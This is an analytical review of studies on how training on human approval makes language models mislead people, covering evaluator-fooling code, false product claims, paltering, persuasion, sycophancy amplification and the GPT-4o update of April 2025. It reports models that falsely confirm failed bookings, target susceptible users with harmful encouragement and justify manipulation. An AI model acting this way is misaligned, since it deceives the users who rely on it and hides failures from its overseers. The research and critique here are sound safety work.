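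Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the models on correctness. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose much less. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than further training alone, caused the problem. The comparison is harder to interpret for the reading task, because the correctness reward did not depend on the argument. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often answered "unsure", which did not count as approval.

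Another weakness of the reading task is that the model may not have seen the passage. The paper's summary of the training data lists the question and the answer options as the model's input, but not the passage. If so, the model had little chance of finding better answers and had to invent any evidence it cited, which would have made looking right much easier than being right. The model could still improve, since the correctness reward did produce better answers, but a model that can read the passage might mislead people less.

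The programming task doesn't have this problem, but its reward formula used only the two easiest tests. The formula imitated hurried evaluators well, though a developer who had all the tests would be unlikely to reward only those two. The time limits also matter. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes. Each task had a single time limit, so the study doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if evaluators had longer.

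The study is strong evidence that RLHF can lead people to accept more wrong answers. It does not show that the answers became less accurate, because about as many were correct as before.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the models' statements are true. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for whether it is true. The study compares two Llama models from *RLHS*, trained with RLHF for users' immediate satisfaction, with the same models before that training.

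In the test, a customer chooses between three products, sees only their prices and asks for a particular feature. The assistant has a list of features. The researchers varied what this list said about the cheapest product, and another language model then classified what the assistant told the customer. For Llama-3-8b, the results were as follows:

| What the assistant's list said | Assistant claimed the feature, before RLHF | Assistant claimed the feature, after RLHF |
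|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The older Llama 2 model changed in much the same way. Meanwhile, the share of replies with the highest satisfaction rating rose above 80 per cent.

By these figures, a "yes" from the assistant is less informative after RLHF. Suppose the list always mentions the feature, and half of all products have it. Before RLHF, the probability that a product has the feature when the assistant says "yes" is 0.875 / (0.875 + 0.118), or 88 per cent. After RLHF, it is 0.978 / (0.978 + 0.679), or 59 per cent, only slightly better than the 50 per cent chance without the assistant's answer. Customers who don't know to discount the assistant's claim will often buy the wrong product.

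Liang and colleagues also studied paltering, or saying something true that leaves a false impression. For example, a salesperson might praise a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became more common after RLHF, and the average loss in customer benefit associated with it grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale. The loss associated with unverified claims hardly changed. Checking only for false statements would therefore miss one of the most harmful changes.

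The evidence on paltering is weaker than the evidence on false product claims, which are easier to verify because the researchers knew the facts. A language model decided which replies contained paltering or empty rhetoric, and it agreed with the majority of human judges in 70 to 90 per cent of cases. But the human judges hardly agreed with each other, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

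The shopping test also closely resembles the setting in which the models learned to satisfy customers. On broader questions about products, services and politics, misleading language increased by only about 4 to 10 per cent. The study shows that one form of RLHF made statements much less true in one kind of conversation, which does not justify applying the 68 per cent figure to chatbots in general.

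### Thumbs-up from users

Paid evaluators usually tell the model nothing about themselves, so the model can only learn what works on evaluators in general. Users are different because they describe their lives and problems in the conversations they later rate. Developers also have commercial reasons to train on users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect and reflect customer satisfaction.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this kind of training with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated.

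In the conversations, users talked about a harmful habit, tried to book a trip, asked whether to try something risky for the first time, or asked political questions. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this, and they tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned the error.

Before training, the model behaved well in almost all the conversations. After a few rounds of training, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraged harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement. Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour.

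In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for conversations about harmful habits. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users susceptible and described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

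Suppose a model is rewarded for each thumbs-up, and 98 per cent of users give one only to sensible advice, while 2 per cent give one only to harmful encouragement. A model that treats everyone alike gets a thumbs-up from 98 per cent of users if it is sensible and from 2 per cent if it is harmful. A model that can tell the groups apart can get one from everyone by giving each group what it rewards. Harmful encouragement can therefore increase the model's reward however small the second group is, provided that the model has clues about who belongs to it and training picks up the pattern. Without those clues, harmful encouragement would earn more than sensible advice only if more than half of users rewarded it.

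Such behaviour is hard to find by testing a model on average users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change, even when all the simulated users in training were susceptible. When only 2 per cent were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful replies in conversations about habits. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy was working.

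The other remedy was having GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful replies before each round of training. The researchers tried giving the filter a plain instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In conversations about habits and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter was worse at detecting this, and a real customer would probably be less likely to notice it than a missing ticket.

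The study's main weakness is that the researchers' instructions determined what the simulated users would reward, so we can't infer from the results how many real people would give a thumbs-up to harmful advice. For the advice on risky choices, the simulation assumed that users who made the harmful choice had a good experience and then rated the conversation more highly, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

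They argue that the results still matter if at least a small minority of real users respond in this way. This is a fair argument that the problem can arise, but it gives little evidence of how often it would. A real company would have noisier ratings and less obvious clues about its users, which could make a group of 2 per cent harder to find. Training such models on real people would be expensive and, for conversations about drug use or violence, hard to justify ethically.

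The booking task shows that rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings can make its statements less true. The users who believed those statements were simulated, so the study can't establish that real people would believe them.

### Choices by an audience

Businesses, political campaigns and social media users care more about being chosen over a competitor than about being rated highly. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to win such contests. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini, simulating 20 different people, compared pairs of messages and picked the one each person would prefer.

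One training method had the model imitate the winning messages. The other also had it predict the audience's comments on both messages. GPT-4o then compared each message with its source to look for false or harmful content. With the second method, the results were as follows:

| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |
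| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |

False statements became more common in five of the six cases, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The clearest case is Qwen on social media, where posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's posts, by contrast, won more often while containing less disinformation.

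The paper's summary makes the results sound more dramatic than this. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent is a relative increase, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. For elections, the summary combines one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in disinformation.

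The results also depend on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation in sales still increased, as did populist language in campaign statements. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

In one test, real people compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training, and chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. This is very close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation, so the training did make pitches more appealing to people. But false claims cannot explain most of that appeal. GPT-4o judged that only 2.6 per cent of the trained model's pitches contained a misrepresentation. Even if all of those had won, they would account for at most 1.3 of the 5.9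 points by which the model beat an even split in the simulation.

The study gives moderate evidence that competing for an audience can make a model's statements less true. It doesn't show that models won because of false statements, or that anyone believed them. Real buyers may know more than the simulated ones, who saw the pitches but not the product descriptions. El and Zou note that people with outside knowledge might penalise invented details, which would weaken the effect.

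### Changes of opinion

The most direct way to reward an agent for what people believe is to measure their opinions before and after a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) took these measurements with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again.

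The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will shift someone's opinion. In later conversations, the language model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method selects among the language model's replies without changing the model itself, so it applies less optimization pressure than full reinforcement learning.

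For the open Llama models, this selection made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive on the 100-point scale, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Both changes were statistically significant. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5, persuasiveness rose by only about 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts may have been too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

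A second method trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points, while persuasiveness did not change significantly. Learning from persuasive examples therefore doesn't always make a model less accurate. In this study, accuracy fell under the method that selected replies for their predicted effect on the listener.

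Much of the persuasion seems to come from the number of claims a model makes. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. Selecting replies by predicted effect added about one claim per conversation for the Llama models, and telling a model to use facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other instruction. That instruction also made some models' claims less accurate. For example, 62 per cent of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under the others.

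Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive settings would make 22 claims per conversation, about 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims and 16 per cent. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which leaves little time to check 22 claims.

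False claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, though. Telling the largest Llama model to use made-up information made its claims less accurate but did not make it more persuasive. Across the study, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because a model runs out of accurate ones that support its side.

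This study used a very large sample of real people, but it doesn't show that they came to believe something false. The researchers measured the accuracy of the models' claims, not of the participants' factual beliefs, and someone who changes their mind about a tax or a housing policy may have good reasons. The models' goal of persuading also came from their instructions. The study does provide good evidence that selecting replies for their effect on opinion can make a model's statements slightly less accurate.

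Honest evidence can't change the average belief of Kamenica and Gentzkow's ideal judge. In this study, however, the models argued for assigned positions from across the political spectrum, and average agreement moved towards the assigned position by about 9 points. Agreement with a policy isn't a probability, so the comparison is loose, but participants don't seem to have fully allowed for the fact that they heard only one side. An agent rewarded for getting people to hold one fixed belief could therefore gain by giving them one-sided arguments.

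More recent models persuade people better than experts do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people, the strongest of whom were motivated with cash prizes. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public. They also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

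The AI systems' main advantage was speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Hackenburg and colleagues prompted these models to persuade but did not train them to, so their results are not evidence of what models learn from rewards. But they suggest that a reward for changing people's beliefs would now be applied to systems that are already very good at doing so.

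### Do the models intend to deceive?

A researcher could apply Ward and colleagues' test for intention to the booking assistant by telling the model that the customer will give a thumbs-up whatever it reports. If the false confirmations then stopped, that would suggest the model had been making them to get the thumbs-up. If they continued, training had probably just made "your booking is confirmed" a habitual reply. Either way, the false confirmations count as deception under the broader definition, which doesn't require intention.

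The strongest evidence about what the models "know" comes from Liang and colleagues, who compared the shopping assistants' claims with their beliefs. They estimated a belief by asking the model a multiple-choice question about the product and recording p, the probability it gave to the answer that the product has the feature. The claim y is 1 if the assistant tells the customer that the product has the feature and 0 if it says otherwise. Their Bullshit Index is

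BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An index of 0 means that the claims follow the beliefs exactly, and an index of 1 means that the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, while the beliefs themselves stayed mostly accurate. The models could still identify the right answer in a multiple-choice question, but what they told customers depended on it less.

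This rules out confusion as the main explanation, but it is not evidence of lying in the strict sense. Someone who always says the opposite of what they believe would also have an index of 0, because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation. A high index indicates that the model says much the same thing whatever it believes, which is why the paper uses Frankfurt's term. Liang and colleagues go further and call the outcome a system prioritises its "effective intent", but one can accept their measurements without accepting that description. The "belief" is only the model's answer to a different kind of question, and training may have changed how the model talks to customers without changing how it answers test questions.

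To look for intention, Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasoning privately before replying, which it had not done during training. The model's reasoning and advice changed when the same user was described in a way that made them sound susceptible. The model sometimes wrote that it should manipulate the user for the user's own good, but openly harmful motives were rare. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when that required misreading the situation.

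Taken literally, some of this reasoning describes a plan to manipulate people, but earlier research has found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer. Williams and colleagues think training may have taught the model to justify whatever earned a reward, and they draw no firm conclusion about its intentions. The change in advice is better evidence than the written reasoning because it shows that the model responds to signs of susceptibility, though it could do so through a learned association, without any plan.

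Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading programs from the model's internal activity. They adapted a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On the model trained with RLHF, the method did little better than guessing. Misleading behaviour may produce different internal activity when it was not trained in deliberately. It is also possible that the model had no internal representation of its programs as wrong, which would have left the method with nothing to detect.

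## Is sycophancy caused by training on human approval?

Training on human approval can make a language model more sycophantic, but researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy in ordinary chatbots comes from it. The shopping and booking assistants learned to please people under rewards that researchers set up for an experiment. But a commercial chatbot goes through several kinds of training, and any of them could teach it to agree too readily.

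The usual explanation is a chain of three steps:

- People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them.
- A reward model trained on their choices learns to give agreement a higher score.
- Training against that reward model makes agreement much more common.

The idea that training on human approval causes sycophancy goes back to Perez and colleagues (2022), who used language models to write tests of other models' behaviour. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that they found larger models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer. Sharma and colleagues (2023) then checked five AI assistants for answers that matched users' views, gave in to users on matters of fact, or copied their mistakes. They also examined people's choices between answers, and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's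 beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the third step mathematically. RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_base)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model, π_base. The penalty weight λ determines how much reward a given change has to earn. The best policy for this objective is

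π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers another, Z cancels and the odds of agreement change by a simple factor:

odds after training = odds before training × exp((r_agree − r_correct) / λ)

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20 per cent of the time and otherwise corrects the user. The odds of agreement are 0.25. If agreement earns 0.2 more reward than correction and λ is 0.05, training multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55. The odds rise to about 13.6, so the trained model agrees about 93 per cent of the time.

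The raters behind this reward need not have liked agreement very much. By the standard formula linking scores to choices, a lead of 0.2 means that they picked the agreeable answer 55 per cent of the time. A reward model can represent that slight majority perfectly and still produce a chatbot that agrees almost always. The size of the effect depends on λ and on the starting model, as these figures for the same reward advantage show:

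| Penalty weight λ | Odds multiplied by | Agreement after training, if 1% before | Agreement after training, if 20% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 36% | 93% |

Under the same formula, training can also reduce sycophancy. If the reward model scores correction 0.2 higher than agreement, training with λ at 0.05 lowers agreement from 20 per cent to about half a per cent. Optimisation strengthens whichever tendency the reward model has learned to favour.

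In practice, answers of the same kind get different rewards, and a few with unusually high rewards can determine whether training increases sycophancy. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0, 95 per cent of agreeing answers have a reward of −0.1, and the other 5 per cent, perhaps the most charming ones, have a reward of 0.4. Agreement then has a lower average reward than correction. With a heavy penalty (λ = 1), training lowers the rate of agreement from 20 to about 19 per cent. With a light penalty (λ = 0.05), training raises it to 97 per cent, because the charming answers become much more common. A developer who checked only the average reward would wrongly expect sycophancy to fall in the second case.

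The raters' average preference can also mislead a developer. A reward model learns from the log-odds of people's choices, in which a near-unanimous choice counts for much more than a narrow one. Suppose raters compare answers that agree with the user to answers that correct the user. In nine out of ten comparisons, they choose agreement 60 per cent of the time, but in the tenth they choose it only 1 per cent of the time because the agreeing answer is absurd. Raters then choose agreement 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average log-odds of agreement are about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction on average.

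These results assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but they show that a small bias in people's choices is enough, in principle, to cause strong sycophancy.

### Do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues found that publicly available reward models favoured agreement with a user's mistake on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and had a model write, for each prompt, 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then compared the average scores that the reward models gave to each set. The share of prompts where agreement scored higher was slightly larger when the user challenged the model's first answer than when the user tentatively suggested a wrong one.

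The reward models therefore favoured the correction on most prompts. The researchers had also instructed the model that wrote the answers to agree or to correct, so its answers may differ from those it would write without that instruction.

To test amplification, Shapira and colleagues had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement in the first test, and reduced it where the reward had favoured correction. This fits the theory, but the test is not very demanding, because it selected answers using the same kind of scores that had been used to sort the prompts. A model trained with full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

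There is also some direct evidence about people's choices. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which tests for social sycophancy (protecting users' desired self-image), examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three public preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language than rejected ones. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, which is arguably the more harmful habit.

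A rater might reward agreement because it seems kinder to the user, even if the rater doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater might hold the same mistaken belief and prefer the answer that confirms it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second cause makes sycophancy worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as when users give a thumbs-up to answers to their own questions. They did not test the conjecture.

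### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial chatbot involved thumbs-up ratings. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

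OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). The update combined several changes, partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also wrote that the model's memory of earlier conversations worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

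A calculation with invented numbers shows how adding one signal could have this result. In this example, the primary signal gives agreement a disadvantage of 0.3 and users' ratings give it an advantage of 0.4. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, agreement has a net disadvantage of 0.16. With equal weights, it has a net advantage of 0.05. If a model starts out agreeing 20 per cent of the time and λ is 0.05, the first weighting lowers that rate to 1 per cent and the second raises it to 40 per cent, though the signals themselves are the same in both cases.

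OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI weighed this against the positive results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

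The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which of two answers users prefer, and the update had added much the same signal to the reward. If users give more thumbs-up ratings to answers that agree with them, a test that counts those ratings will score a more sycophantic model as an improvement. The expert testers were useful because their judgement did not depend on those ratings.

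The case is weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and published no results from removing each change separately. The episode makes it plausible that users' ratings can increase sycophancy in a widely used product. It doesn't explain the milder sycophancy of other chatbots, or even of the version OpenAI restored.

### Sycophancy before preference training

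Developers usually train chatbots in three stages. Pre-training teaches a base model to continue text of all kinds. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference training teaches it to favour answers preferred by people or by models standing in for them. If training on human approval were the main cause of sycophancy, we would expect most of it to appear during preference training.

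Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage. They used three kinds of test. In SycEval, a user disputes the model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the score reflects how often the model switches to a wrong one. In the opinion test by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their background and beliefs, and the score is how often the model sides with them. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in personal advice. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

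| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (facts) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval (facts) | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval (facts) | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez (opinions) | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez (opinions) | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
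| Perez (opinions) | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT (social) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT (social) | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT (social) | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Across all nine, the average change was about 0.3 points. Every model's score before preference training was at least 92 per cent of its score afterwards. On the opinion test, even the base models sided with the user about 72 per cent of the time. They may have learned that a text which opens with someone's opinions usually continues with similar opinions.

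The largest single increase after supervised fine-tuning also came outside preference training. OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the last stage of its training.

The 92 per cent figure understates the importance of preference training in some cases. On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50, so only the part of a score above 50 indicates sycophancy. By that measure, Tülu 3 had 83 per cent of its later sycophancy before preference training. During preference training, the share of cases in which it disagreed with the user fell by almost half, from 15 to 8 per cent.

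Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They measured how a model's internal activity differs between agreeing and disagreeing with a user's stated opinion, then checked how strongly each set of training examples produced the pattern for agreement. On average, examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training produced it to a similar degree. But supervised fine-tuning used between 7 and 43 times as many examples, and the four datasets that produced the pattern most strongly for each model came from that stage.

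Preference training teaches a model to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one, so the difference within each pair matters more than this comparison of averages. Yang and colleagues report that the chosen answers produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones in all three model families. The first step of the causal chain therefore seems to hold in their data too.

The result has two other limits. The models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems, and none of them learned from the thumbs-up ratings of millions of users. Also, larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, so the small models could have inherited sycophancy that approval had caused in the larger ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and, as a first check, scored a dataset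 of human preferences. They found that it produced the pattern less than either kind of training data did, but this doesn't rule out inherited sycophancy.

The findings are compatible with the formal theory, which concerns how training amplifies sycophancy rather than where it begins. Shapira and colleagues state that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create it, and their reward models favoured correction more often than agreement. Preference training should therefore increase sycophancy in some models and reduce it in others, as it did here. The earlier training stages also affect how much sycophancy there is to amplify. In the table of penalty weights, the same reward produced 36 per cent agreement in a model that started at 1 per cent, and 93 per cent in one that started at 20 per cent.

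Yang and colleagues found evidence against the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in every model. They point out that this claim places the responsibility on users' preferences. If sycophancy comes mostly from example answers, it depends more on which answers developers choose to include in the training data.

### Sycophancy from training for warmth

A model can also become more sycophantic without being rewarded for agreement. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate these replies through supervised fine-tuning, without ratings or a reward model.

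The warmer models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. (The paper's summary mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increases on the four sets of questions were between 4.9 and 8.6.) When the user stated a false belief, the warmer models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and when the user also expressed an emotion, it was 12.1 points higher.

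A control experiment makes it unlikely that retraining alone caused the errors. The researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates rose by at most 3 points or fell by as much as 13, depending on the test. With one exception, the warmer models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not generally become less capable. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also raised errors, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

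Ibrahim and colleagues think the models may resemble people, who often soften the truth to protect a relationship. Warmth and agreement probably occur together in the text that models learn from, so training for one could strengthen the other. But all five models had already been trained as assistants, which may have created part of the link.

Training on human approval might also cause sycophancy by making models warmer. If raters reward a warm tone, and a warmer model agrees with more false beliefs, then training on their approval can increase sycophancy even if they never prefer a false answer to a true one. Developers would not prevent this by removing every comparison in which a false answer won.

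### What the tests measure

The evidence in the dispute over causes comes from tests that define sycophancy differently. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways researchers test for it: giving the user a personality and opinions, asking the model whether it is sure, inserting misleading keywords, pairing an image with a false description, and asking another language model to judge the answers. Sycophancy means trying to win someone's approval, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceived the behaviour.

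Behaviour that looks sycophantic can have other explanations. A model that changes its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" might be unstable rather than sycophantic, and one that adapts to a user's background might be personalising its answer, which many users want. Batzner and colleagues suggest using a more neutral term such as "agreeableness bias" unless researchers have asked people whether they see the behaviour as sycophantic. Their review is short and mostly covers work from before 2025, but Yang and colleagues' tests also rely on language models as judges.

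The objection affects ELEPHANT most, because it counts a reply as more sycophantic if it acknowledges the user's feelings or makes suggestions instead of giving orders. *FIGS* (2026), a newer test for longer conversations, is designed not to penalise empathy in this way. *FIGS* reports an experiment in which a recent OpenAI model wrote cold replies that scored as low as possible on ELEPHANT. These replies passed as free of sycophancy, but most failed the part of FIGS that checks for appropriate validation. The sharp rise in ELEPHANT scores after supervised fine-tuning may therefore partly reflect models learning ordinary politeness. The results on facts and opinions don't have this problem.

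In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter definition. An answer is sycophantic if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer less sound, for instance by leaving out a needed correction. Comforting someone after a failed exam isn't sycophantic by this definition, but agreeing, without evidence, that the examiner was biased would be. So far they have tried the definition on only 48 examples.

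Studies of how readily models give in to users also tend to test older models than the ones people now use. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by asking them whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. A simulated user then contradicted every answer. The models abandoned a correct answer in 13 to 27.5 per cent of trials. Models with built-in reasoning did not resist significantly better than the others.

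These figures warrant some caution. On average, the models abandoned a correct answer in 19.4 per cent of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1 per cent, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but the paper reports a drop of only 6.3. The models' first answers were right only 60 per cent of the time, so giving some weight to a second opinion was sometimes reasonable. All six models predate the leading models of late 2026, so their results can't show whether newer ones are better or worse.

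### How agreeable answers affect users

A large user study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), suggests that users prefer sycophantic advice and are more convinced that they are right after receiving it. The study first compared 11 models, most from the same period as GPT-4o, with people. It reports that the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did.

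One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The percentages from these tests leave out answers that took no clear side. On general requests for advice, a typical model took a clear side in only 885 of 3,027 answers, so the results don't mean that chatbots endorse about half of everything users tell them.

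Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. The supportive replies affected people's views in all three:

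| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

These effects did not differ significantly between replies with a warm tone and replies with a neutral one, or between people told that the reply came from a human and people told that it came from an AI system. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. They suggest this as one reason for the change in people's willingness to apologise.

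The live chat is the most realistic of the experiments, and its effects were the smallest. Nobody had judged who was at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The experiments also measured people's intentions after a single conversation, not whether they later apologised. They give good evidence that sycophantic advice changes how people judge themselves, at least briefly, but not that it damages their relationships in the long run.

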